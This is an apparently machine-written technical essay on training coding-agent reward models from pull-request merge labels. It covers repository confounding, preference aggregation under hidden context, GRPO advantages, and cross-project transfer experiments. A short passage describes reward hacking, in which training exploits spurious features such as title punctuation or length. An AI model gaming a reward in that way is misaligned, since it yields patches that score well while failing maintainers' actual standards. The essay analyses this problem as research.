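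Wang and colleagues also tried a finer label, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged diff. This could capture some of the local objections that a merge label hides. If Birch's contributor had made the requested revision, for example, few of the original lines would have survived. They prefer this label, partly because of its scores. When the models also learned to predict 24 behaviours, such as insufficient testing, it gave an AUC of 0.69, against 0.58 for merging. Without that extra task, the two labels were almost level, at 0.65 and 0.64. Each model predicted its own label, so the scores don't come from the same test.

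### Visible repository

If the model can read the repository along with the change, it can give Alder and Birch different baselines and weights instead of averaging across them. It could do this by memorising each project, which would be useless in a new one, or by learning the conditional rule.

Define *m*(*x*, *r*) as +½ if the change does what the project does and −½ if it doesn't. Then

$$w_r\,s(x) = \kappa\,m(x,r)$$

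where κ is 1.79 for both Alder and Birch. The weights on using a helper were opposites, but the weight on matching the project is the same, so labels from one project now support what the model learns from the other. The conditional rule would also cover the conflict between Django and Flask over issue numbers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ran into this effect while preparing an experiment. They wanted to study a model with no information about which standard applied, so they combined two sets of chatbot comparisons, one labelled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. But the prompts indicated the standard, because the harmlessness set consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The models applied the harmlessness standard to those prompts and the helpfulness standard to ordinary questions. To remove this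 information, the researchers had to relabel half of the data using the opposite standard.

A repository's conventions may be hard to infer. The model can't prefer `setting_or_default` if the input leaves out the file that defines it, and the existing code can suggest the wrong rule, as JUnit's mixture of `e` and `t` did.

The labeled changes also have to vary. If every change that Birch receives uses the helper, no label shows what would happen to one that didn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this requirement overlap and tested it with an extended version of the same chatbot data. They trained three models with each label marked as being about helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often the type of prompt matched the label's standard. When the two always matched in training, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched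 examples, barely better than guessing, even though the standard was included in their input. Accuracy rose as mismatches became more common in training. A model with a separate output for each standard did better than one that received the standard as an additional input.

Merge data may have poor overlap because experienced contributors copy the local style and formatters correct those who don't. Experienced contributors probably also write better code, so following conventions would be correlated with quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on comparisons in which two desirable properties, truthfulness and following instructions, were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on examples where the two tended to conflict. Accuracy was 64.5% when the properties had been unrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. If tidy, conventional code and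 correct code nearly always occur together, a model has little evidence of which one the maintainer rewarded.

### Comparisons inside one repository

Another option is to train on pairs, each with one merged and one rejected change from the same repository. Under the merge model, the log-odds that *x* rather than *x*′ is the merged one are

$$\big[b_r+q(x)+w_r s(x)\big]-\big[b_r+q(x')+w_r s(x')\big] = q(x)-q(x')+w_r\big[s(x)-s(x')\big]$$

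Pairing a merged change with a rejected one from the same project cancels out that project's baseline merge rate. In pairs where only one title ends in a full stop, the merged change has it half the time in both projects, so the full stop no longer gets false credit. Pairing changes at random across projects doesn't remove the false credit, because a pair may compare a merge in the lenient project with a rejection in the strict one. Where exactly one change in such a pair has the full stop, it would be the merged one 87% of the time.

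The style weights don't cancel. When exactly one change in a pair uses a shared helper, that change is the merged one in six of seven Birch pairs and one of seven Alder pairs. A model without information about the repository would still average the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that anything a prompt adds equally to both answers drops out of the comparison, but a prompt can also change which answer is better, as when a summary should be shorter than a story.

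Other differences inside a project remain too. Its maintainers may have become stricter over the years, or one of the two changes may have addressed a more urgent problem. Comparing several attempts at the same task removes these, and a common way of training language models does so. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts, a test or reward model scores each one, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula for the advantage of attempt *i*:

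$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

*R*ᵢ is the attempt's score and *G* is the number of attempts. All the attempts are for the same repository, so the repository's baseline raises every score equally and the subtraction removes it.

### How a biased reward model passes on its bias

Using real merge decisions in GRPO would require maintainers to judge every attempt, so a reward model would normally replace them. If that model was trained on pooled labels, it adds false credit for full stops to the scores of particular attempts, and subtracting the group's average doesn't remove it.

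If four attempts were equally good and two had a full stop in the title, an unbiased reward model would give all four the same score, and the agent would learn nothing from them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that implementations then skip the group or add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero. The biased reward model adds 1.94 to the scores of the two attempts with full stops. The mean of the four scores is then 0.97 above the lower score and their standard deviation is also 0.97, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training pushes the agent towards using full stops in titles.

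Dividing by the standard deviation makes small biases matter more. If the false credit were 0.02 instead of 1.94, the advantages would still be close to +1 and −1, because nothing else distinguishes the attempts. Real attempts usually differ in quality too, so the bias accounts for less of the variation in reward. But as the agent improves and its attempts become equally good, a useless feature could account for more of that variation.

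*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the general problem of reward hacking, in which a feature such as length affects the learned reward but not the true one, and training then exploits that feature. With merge labels, a developer therefore has to remove the baselines while training the reward model, rather than waiting until agent training.

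### Preference learning with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the most general account of what a model learns when its input lacks relevant information, which they call hidden context. For merge labels, the hidden context could be the repository, its rules or the maintainer who made the decision.

Their theorem concerns the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to train a reward model on comparisons. It assumes that the probability of choosing option *a* over option *b* depends on the difference between two scores. If hidden context also affects the choices, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count:

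$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of options, and the probability averages over the hidden context. Borda count is an old voting rule in which a candidate earns points for each rival that a voter ranks lower. It can reject the majority's favourite. This is one of the paper's examples, with projects in place of its unnamed contexts:

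| Share of projects | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

Most projects prefer patch A to either alternative, but B has the higher Borda count, 0.60 to A's 0.57. B scores higher because it beats C in 90% of projects. In the original example, A also has by far the highest average value.

A model can even favour an option that few people strongly prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes an example with three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but the learned ranking puts medium first. Similarly, a model might favour an error handler that both logs a failure and passes it on, even though most projects in the pool want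 only one of the two.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third option's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. They then tested 1,519 questions from real opinion surveys and could change the ranking in 20% of them by changing how often each answer appeared.

### How far merge labels meet the assumptions

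The theorem makes assumptions that merge labels meet only in part:

| Assumption | Merge labels |
|---|---|
| Each label compares two options | Each label is a yes or no about one change |
| All pairs are equally likely to come up | Most changes go to a single project |
| Hidden context is unrelated to the options on offer | Contributors adapt their changes to the project |
| Unlimited data, and a model able to learn any scores | Plausible for common styles, less so for rare ones |

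The first difference is helpful because a model trained directly on yes-or-no labels learns the average merge rate, as in the formula for pooled labels, rather than a Borda count. A developer who converts the labels into pairs introduces Borda-style voting.

The third and more serious difference is that Siththaranjan and colleagues assume every pair of options is compared in the same mix of contexts. Their theorem therefore covers conflicting styles but not the false credit for full stops. That error arises because different projects receive different changes, which is the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study.

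According to the paper, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and similarly distributed for every option. That condition might hold for two bug fixes that differ only in correctness, but it fails for shared helpers, where knowing the project changes which option is better.

In general, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Merge labels similarly don't show how strongly a maintainer objected to a pull request. A maintainer may have closed one pull request over a fatal flaw and another over a naming problem that would have taken a minute to fix, and both get the label "closed unmerged".

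*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average value this kind of training can lose. The loss can be unlimited when the two options in each comparison aren't drawn independently and training must keep the model close to its starting point. The result is relevant here because pairs from one repository are not independent draws from the whole pool. But it describes the worst case, and training on an actual collection of projects may lose far less.

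### Repository terms and reweighting

The most direct way to correct for unequal baselines is to estimate them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) analyses agent pull requests with the model `merged ~ agent + period + (1|repo)`, where the last term gives each repository its own intercept. A developer could do the same in a reward model by learning one extra number for each repository. That number can be dropped after training because it never affects the ranking of changes within a project.

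This kind of intercept pulls repositories with few pull requests towards the overall average, so some false credit can remain. The Mundlak device, which *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) uses to compare comments on agent and human pull requests, adds each repository's average for a feature as another variable. In the full-stop example, the averages of 0.9 and 0.1 would account for the whole difference in merge rates, and the full stop itself would get a weight of zero. The method can't help with a property that barely changes within a repository, such as the size of its codebase.

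Intercepts can't account for projects that prefer conflicting styles. A separate style weight for each repository would, but only where a project has enough merged and rejected changes of both styles. For a new project, the model could use only the average weight.

Reweighting changes how much each label counts. Giving Alder and Birch equal weight stops Birch from dominating, but the model then learns no preference about helpers, which suits neither project. Reweighting works better against false credit. If changes with and without a full stop count equally within each project, the pooled merge rate is 65% for both kinds of change. But each unusual pull request then has to count nine times as much as a common one, so a few mislabelled cases could badly skew the results. The developer also has to know which feature to balance, and code has too many to list.

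### Distributional rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They summarise this with *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the visible input explains. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

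The low end of each range then served as the score, so an option had to do reasonably well by both standards. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the most cautious distributional model. The distributional model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

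Caution is less attractive for conventions. Suppose Alder and Birch would each merge 55% of changes written in some third way. A cautious agent would choose that option because its worst result is better than 40%, but reading either repository would have shown the agent how to reach 80% there. The agent would do better to treat a wide range as a reason to examine the project more closely or ask the maintainer.

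A single merge label per project can't show how much merge rates vary across projects. If the pooled merge rate is 60%, every project might merge such changes 60% of the time, or 60% of projects might always merge them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar limit for preference comparisons, which can't identify different types of annotator when each label is a single choice between two answers. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two labels from the same person is enough to estimate how much people disagree. GitHub records the repository for every pull request, so merge labels from the same project can be linked unless a developer discards that information.

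### Separate scores for quality and fit

Based on the merge model, a reward could have two parts, one for code quality that transfers across projects and one for fit with a project's conventions. Merge labels from many projects could train the quality score, while the fit score would depend on the repository.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which is one way to build this. The model learns a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each annotator a weight for each one. For code, the functions might measure the use of existing helpers or how far errors travel before something handles them. A new project would then need only enough past decisions to estimate its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few labelled examples in its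 input. For a project, those examples could be recent merges and rejections.

Other designs combine several complete reward models. *MiCRo* (2025) mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt, while *AllotNet* (2026), a model of decisions about humanitarian aid, bases the weights on recorded facts about the context. Both address the risk that a single reward blends the preferences of groups that disagree.

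A fit score can be computed without merge labels. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a method in which a language model inspects the issue and the repository, writes a list of criteria for that task, and scores finished patches against it. Birch's list could include using `setting_or_default`, if the model found it. This method avoids both the false credit and the averaging, but the criteria might include rules that no maintainer enforces.

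The boundary between the two scores depends on the training data. Lin and Brown acknowledge that their division into shared and individual preferences isn't unique, and neither is the division here. If all the projects in the pool have the same style weight, their labels don't distinguish that style from quality. A reward model trained only on Python projects could include underscores in function names in its quality score, then give a lower score to a Java project's `readFile`, which follows Java's usual convention.

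## Experiments on transfer, pooled training and adaptation to one project

An agent trained on pull requests from many projects could carry over any of three things to a new project: general engineering skill, a house style that most of the training projects share, or a rule of following the new project's own conventions. General skill should help in every project. A house style should help in projects that share it and hurt in those that don't. The rule should help in both kinds of project, provided that the agent can see the project's code or history.

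### Moving a predictor to another project

The simplest experiment trains a program to predict merges in one place and tries it in another. Islam, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews*, did this with a predictor called PredCR. Their data are 146,612 code changes from LibreOffice, Eclipse and GerritHub, which all use the review tool Gerrit. They judged PredCR by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

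| Trained on | Tested on LibreOffice | Tested on Eclipse | Tested on GerritHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice (4 sub-projects) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Eclipse (64 sub-projects) | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GerritHub (48 sub-projects) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

PredCR scores 0.84 to 0.86 when the training and test data come from the same source, and 0.64 to 0.81 when they don't. Islam and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures aren't comparable. When they used one source, they sorted the changes by date and always trained on earlier changes to predict later ones. When they used two, they trained on all of one dataset and tested on all of the other, so the model could learn from changes made years after the ones it was predicting. For example, GerritHub's changes run from 2016 to 2018 and Eclipse's from 2012 to 2016. The true drop in score from moving the predictor to another source could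 therefore be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

It is safer to compare two outside models on the same test data. On Eclipse, the model trained on GerritHub scored 0.81 and the one trained on LibreOffice scored 0.64. LibreOffice supplied far more changes (56,241 against 33,020), but from only 4 sub-projects, compared with GerritHub's 48. Variety in the training data may therefore matter more than volume, although three sources are too few to establish this. Because the Eclipse and GerritHub data each combine sub-projects, their "same source" results already involve pooled training.

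### What PredCR transfers

PredCR uses 25 features in five groups. Islam and colleagues trained a separate model on each group, within each source, and averaged the results:

| Features | AUC alone |
|---|---|
| Reviewers: number, experience, recent reviews | 0.77 |
| Author: experience, activity, recent merges | 0.67 |
| Project: activity, recent merge rate | 0.58 |
| Code: lines, files and directories changed | 0.57 |
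| Text: length and apparent purpose of the description | 0.53 |

The code features measure only the size and spread of a change, not names, helpers or how functions handle errors. Leaving out the code features lowered the AUC by less than 0.01, while leaving out the reviewer features lowered it by 0.11 to 0.16.

Several of the other features come from the receiving project's own recent records, such as the share of the author's changes that the sub-project merged in the past 60 days. A model trained on Eclipse can learn that a project will probably merge more work from people whose work it has merged lately, then apply this to LibreOffice using LibreOffice's records. This is a conditional rule, but it is about the people submitting changes rather than their code.

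These features can still reflect local knowledge of the code. In one case from the GerritHub data, a contributor proposed adding a command to a software image. An experienced reviewer knew of a better way that made the change unnecessary, and the contributor abandoned the change. Islam and colleagues use the case to show why reviewers' experience matters. PredCR can measure that experience, but it has no information about the better alternative. Its results on new projects therefore don't show whether those projects have the same standards for code.

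In *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, Ahmed and Eisty (2025) tried to transfer a different judgement between projects, namely whether a review comment is useful. A comment usually counts as useful if the code's author acted on it. They used comments from Google's Chromium browser, OpenStack's Nova and four commercial systems, and gave their models only the text of each comment. They present their cross-project tests as evidence that the models generalise.

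If useful comments are recognisable across projects, reviewers probably phrase good requests in similar ways, though they may not request the same things. The comment "Use `setting_or_default` here" is specific and easy to act on, and a model could detect this without information on whether the helper exists. A poor result on another project would also be ambiguous, because the datasets define usefulness differently. In the Chromium data, a comment counts as useful if the author clicked "Done", while people labelled the comments in the other two datasets by hand.

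### Predictors tested on familiar repositories

A high score does not measure transfer if the test includes repositories that the model has already seen. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used only information available when someone opens a pull request. They split the data into five parts with similar shares of merged pull requests, and tested on each part after training on the other four. They did not keep each repository's pull requests together, so the same repository could appear in both the training and test data.

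The same repository could therefore appear in both training and testing. The features included its star and fork counts, which nearly identify it. If a repository with 4,812 stars merged nearly everything in the training data, a model could learn to predict more merges for that star count without learning anything about the changes.

The main results also look better than they are. Pansuriya and colleagues report an *F*₁ score of 0.958 for their best model. This score combines precision (the share of predicted merges that were correct) with recall (the share of actual merges that the model found). But maintainers merged 91.8% of the pull requests, so a program that always predicts "merged" has a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 1:

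$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.918\times1}{0.918+1}\approx0.957$$

The best model's AUC was only 0.676, and it fell to 0.609 when the data contained equal numbers of human and agent pull requests. The lengths of the description and title were among the strongest predictors. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest that agents' descriptions follow more regular patterns than people's, so these features may partly reveal whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

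A test of transfer would keep all of a repository's pull requests in the same split, so that the model never trains on a test repository. It would also calculate the AUC separately for each test repository, so that guessing which repositories are lenient wouldn't improve the model's score.

Who made the merge decision also matters. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the user who submitted them, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. A model trained on the agent labels would mostly learn what people accept from agents they run themselves. Islam and colleagues avoided this problem by removing changes reviewed by their own authors.

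### Agents trained to match merged patches

Developers of coding agents have mostly used merged pull requests as examples to match. SWE-RL, which Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2025, gives a model an issue and the relevant code and asks for a patch. The reward is the similarity between that patch and the one the project merged:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

*M* is the number of characters that match in order, and *T* is the total length of the two patches. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

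This reward contains local information. If Birch merged a fix that uses `setting_or_default`, a working fix without the helper scores lower. But similarity doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Applied to single lines, it gives these scores:

| Merged code | Agent's code | Similarity | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 30` | `return 60` | 0.89 | wrong default |
| `read_file(path)` | `readFile(path)` | 0.90 | different naming style, if both functions exist |

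The reward also favours choices that no one could infer from the project, such as the name `get_annotation` for a new function in pylint. The training data contain no rejected patches, so they don't show which differences from the merged version a maintainer would have accepted.

Wei and colleagues removed the repositories in SWE-bench from their training data, then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 41% of the issues. This result is evidence of general skill, since the model fixed bugs in projects outside that training set. It doesn't show how well the patches fitted those projects, because the benchmark only runs tests.

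Zhu and colleagues built the training set of about 2 million merged pull requests and call their method Clean-PR. Their model learns to reproduce each merged edit from the pull request's description, any linked issues and the files involved. A second stage of training divides repairs into three tasks: finding the right file, finding the right function or class inside it, and writing the patch. Together, the two stages raised the share of issues solved by 13.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 12.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with a standard version of the same model.

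Part of this training teaches the model not to make unnecessary edits, which is useful in any project. Zhu and colleagues mixed the correct files with files that an earlier model had wrongly marked as relevant. The right answer for the irrelevant files was to leave them unchanged.

Other steps remove local conventions from what the model learns. The researchers dropped pull requests that changed only documentation. In the file-finding task, they also removed non-code files, such as those ending in `.md` or `.txt`, from the correct answers. Even when a merged pull request included a changelog entry, the model is not trained to choose the changelog as a file to edit. The agent that extended Jinja's `groupby` filter left out the changelog entry.

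Zhu and colleagues also excluded every SWE-bench repository from their corpus, but they started with Qwen2.5-Coder, which had already been trained on a large amount of public code that may have included those projects. They measured whether the tests passed, whether the patch could be applied, and whether the model found the right files and lines. None of these measures shows whether the new code followed local conventions.

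SWE-RL and Clean-PR both give the model some of the surrounding code, so it could learn the conditional rule that merged patches usually match the files around them. It could equally learn the most common Python style, which would suit most SWE-bench projects because all of them are in Python. The test scores would be the same either way.

OpenAI aimed more directly at maintainers' preferences with codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent when it launched in May 2025. According to *Introducing Codex*, the company used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model to write code that resembles human style and matches people's preferences in pull requests, and to keep running tests until they passed. OpenAI did not explain how it measured those preferences, so the reward could have come from merge decisions, people's ratings or another model's judgement. OpenAI has since released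 much stronger models.

| System | Training signal | Test repositories kept out of this training | Local fit measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | similarity to the merged patch | yes | no |
| Clean-PR | reproducing merged edits | yes | no |
| codex-1 | human style and pull request preferences, and tests | not disclosed | not disclosed |

"Human style" in OpenAI's description is ambiguous. An agent's code could look human because the agent learned a typical style from many projects, or because it adapts to each project's conventions. Maintainers of typical projects would be satisfied with either, so the difference would show only in projects with unusual conventions.

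### Merge labels as a reward

Wang and colleagues, who trained a reward model on the merge labels of real conversations with coding agents, also tested whether its judgements were useful elsewhere. They had agents attempt SWE-bench tasks eight times and used the model to choose one attempt. The results cover 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed:

| Reward model trained on | AUC for real merges | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
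|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | 0.48 | 45.6% |
| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and 24 behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The model that predicted merges best was no better than chance at choosing a working patch. When it also learned to recognise behaviours such as insufficient testing and incomplete work, it became worse at predicting merges but much better at choosing patches. The knowledge that carried over to the patch benchmark seems to have come mainly from these behaviours, which are faults in almost any project.

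Merge labels may still have contributed, because the comparison does not include a model trained on the behaviours alone. Learning the behaviours also does not guarantee a good result. One model that learned them while predicting the exact share of code that survived to the final merge solved only 45.6% of the tasks.

A model trained only on outcome labels can also learn patterns specific to one agent. A reward model trained only on code survival improved the choice among four attempts by 7.0 percentage points when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made the choice 8.1 points worse than chance when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A model that also learned the behaviours improved the choice for both agents, by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively.

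Wang and colleagues suggest using their model as a reward for reinforcement learning, but the training experiment they report is simpler. They selected equal amounts of past work in three ways, trained a coding model to imitate it, and tested the result on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

| Work used for training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 |
| Random selection | 231 |
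| Highest scores from the reward model | 239 |
| All of the agent's code survived to the final merge | 252 |

The six-issue gain from the reward model is too small to rule out chance. Real outcomes worked better, which suggests that maintainers' decisions can help identify good examples. But the label is code survival rather than merging, and the test again measures whether the code works without measuring whether it fits the project.

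### Which criteria predict a merge

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated what a model trained on merge decisions responds to. Their data cover human preferences in seven fields and include about 45,000 GitHub pull requests. For each kind of decision, they trained three predictors. The first used only checks that a program can run, the second added criteria that a language model can judge from a written description, and the third also used the full text.

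These were the strongest predictors of merging:

| Checks by a program | Criteria judged by a language model |
|---|---|
| no test that used to pass now fails | the message explains what changed and why |
| tests that used to fail now pass | the message is well structured and links to issues |
| the patch applies and the tests run | the change has a single purpose and is easy to review |

Almost every item on this list would count in a change's favour in most projects, which supports the view that a model trained on pooled merge labels learns general quality. Links to issues are a possible exception, because Django requires an issue number in each commit message and Flask forbids one. Such a model could learn to reward the more common practice and apply it to Flask.

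To find out how much the written criteria capture, Spangher and colleagues compared how far each predictor's AUC rises above guessing:

$$\text{share captured}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

If the criteria gave an AUC of 0.70 and the full model 0.75, the criteria would capture 80% of the full model's improvement over chance (0.20/0.25). For decisions about software, which also include votes on programming answers, the criteria did not capture between 8% and 28% of that improvement.

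This remainder does not measure the influence of local conventions. When people examined texts from several fields that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, they often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or novelty. The criteria could also capture some local fit, as the links to issues show.

Spangher and colleagues considered whether groups within a field might have opposite preferences, as Alder and Birch do about helpers. For eight tasks, they trained separate criteria-based predictors for different subfields and combined the results. This did not close the gap with the full model. For votes on short stories, the full model led by 0.126 with separate predictors and by 0.124 with a single one.

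The equivalent experiment for merge decisions would give every repository its own weights for the same criteria. If this improved predictions on new changes, it would be direct evidence that the criteria matter to different degrees in different repositories. To test transfer as well, the researchers would need to hold out whole repositories. Their general method keeps together texts that share a context, such as a prompt or a question.

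### Learning from one project's history

Another approach is to let an agent study the project before it starts work. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, did this with a private codebase used for training AI models. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, learned from 24 old commits in a loop:

1. The agent reads a description of an old task and attempts it without seeing the real solution.
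2. It compares its attempt with the change that the project's experts accepted.
3. It records what it learned in a document of skills, which can include naming habits, internal functions and ways of handling errors. It can also revise or remove earlier entries.

Suppose the agent studied Birch. It might first write its own check for a blank setting, then see that the accepted change used `setting_or_default` and record that new settings should use this helper. The first attempt shows what the agent would have done without local knowledge. It therefore adds some of the variation missing from merge data when every accepted change follows the same convention. However, no maintainer has said that the agent's version was unacceptable.

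Li and colleagues then gave the agent seven later tasks, with and without the skills document. They built the document in four ways. The agent studied the old commits either one after another or separately, and used either all 24 or only those in the same category as the new task. One measure was the Jaccard similarity between the set of files the agent changed and the set the human developer changed.

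If the agent edits files A, B and C and the developer edited A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4 = 50%. The other measure in this table is how much longer the agent's patch was than the developer's:

| How the agent studied | Overlap with skills | Overlap without | Extra length with skills | Extra length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order, all commits | 80% | 61% | 69% | 159% |
| Separately, same category | 80% | 68% | 62% | 88% |
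| Separately, all commits | 81% | 72% | 80% | 106% |
| In order, same category | 71% | 71% | 122% | 113% |

The best result is a gain of 19 percentage points in overlap, and the worst is no gain, with slightly longer patches. The agent without skills had the same seven tasks and no document to study in every row, so it should perform about equally in each, but its overlap ranges from 61% to 72%. Much of the 19-point gain may therefore come from an unusually poor set of runs without the document. The averages over the four rows, 78% overlap with skills and 68% without, give a more believable estimate of the benefit, though they still come from only seven tasks in one codebase.

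Even a reliable gain would not show that the agent had learned local conventions. Changing the right files mostly requires knowing how the codebase is organised, and shorter patches could result from a general lesson such as "write less code". Li and colleagues did have language models compare the patches for redundancy and style, and they report that the skills improved the overall fit. A useful control would be to give the agent a skills document from a different project, which would test whether the benefit comes from general lessons or depends on knowledge of the particular codebase.

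Project history can also help an agent find relevant code. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, built RepoMem, a system that lets an agent search up to 7,000 earlier commits and read summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. In one Django task, Django generated a program without a necessary import. Without RepoMem, the agent followed the code through several files but stopped before reaching the source of the error. A search of old commit messages for "migration" and "import" would have found several related fixes.

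On SWE-bench Verified, the memory raised the share of tasks for which the agent's top five files included every file that needed changing, from 71.6% to 76.5%. The effect varied by repository:

| Repository | Tasks | Average number of past commits | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 34 | 43,900 | +5.9 |
| SymPy | 73 | 39,800 | +2.7 |
| astropy | 22 | 31,200 | 0.0 |
| Django | 231 | 29,200 | +7.4 |
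| scikit-learn | 32 | 25,100 | +3.1 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 17,200 | +11.4 |
| pytest | 18 | 12,400 | +16.7 |
| Others | 46 | 4,500 | −13.1 |

The researchers conclude that repositories with a rich history benefit most, but only the last row supports this. Among the seven named repositories, the two with the shortest histories gained the most, and the system never used more than 7,000 commits from any of them. Some of the differences are also only a few tasks, such as pytest's gain of three and the last row's loss of six. Still, a short or irrelevant history could plausibly mislead an agent. General knowledge would be more valuable in such projects, just as Naturalize's general model seems to have helped most where a project's own code provided weak evidence.

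RepoMem's result supports the view that project-specific knowledge is distinct from general skill. But RepoMem measures only where an agent looks, and an agent could find the right file and then add a function that ignores the file's conventions.

### Instruction files and familiarity

Maintainers can write a project's conventions in a file such as `AGENTS.md` so that an agent doesn't have to infer them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such files. Files generated by language models slightly lowered the share of tasks solved, while files from the projects' own developers slightly raised it. The agents generally followed the instructions, but they also explored and tested more, which made them more expensive to run.

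These results only measure whether the code works, so the files may still improve local fit. In SWE-CC, supplying a file of project rules raised compliance by almost nine percentage points but hardly changed the number of issues solved. Tests alone would not have measured that benefit. An agent that improves when given such a file is using information about the project, but following a written instruction is easier than inferring an unwritten habit from the code.

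Agents also appear to do better in projects that have used them before. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the share of performance fixes that maintainers merged varied with the repository's past experience with the same agent:

| Repository's experience with the agent | Fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Had seen its pull requests but merged none | 31% |
| Had merged 1 to 4 | 51% |
| Had merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
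| Had merged 20 or more | 70% |

This apparent learning curve may not mean that the agent learned anything, since coding agents usually start each task without memory of earlier ones. Projects that dislike an agent's work stop using it, so those with 20 merges are the ones that were satisfied. The people who run the agent may also have learned which tasks to give it and what instructions it needs. An experiment to show that the agent itself adapts would have to give it the same tasks with and without access to the project's history, as Li and colleagues did.

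### How to tell a house style from the conditional rule

None of these experiments changes a project's conventions while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by copying an unfamiliar repository and reversing one convention throughout the copy. For example, a program could rename every function from the `read_file` style to the `readFile` style and update the tests to match, without changing how the software behaves. An agent would then attempt the same tasks in both versions, before and after training on pooled merge labels.

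| What the training taught | Original copy, common convention | Altered copy, rare convention |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | more working patches | more working patches |
| Majority house style | better fit | worse fit |
| Conditional rule | better fit | better fit |

The altered copy would also prevent the agent from relying on its memory of the public version. Naming is the easiest convention to reverse automatically, but a fuller test would include harder ones, such as which functions handle errors. Results might differ between conventions. For example, an agent could adapt its names to the code it sees in every file but still forget the changelog, which it has to look for.
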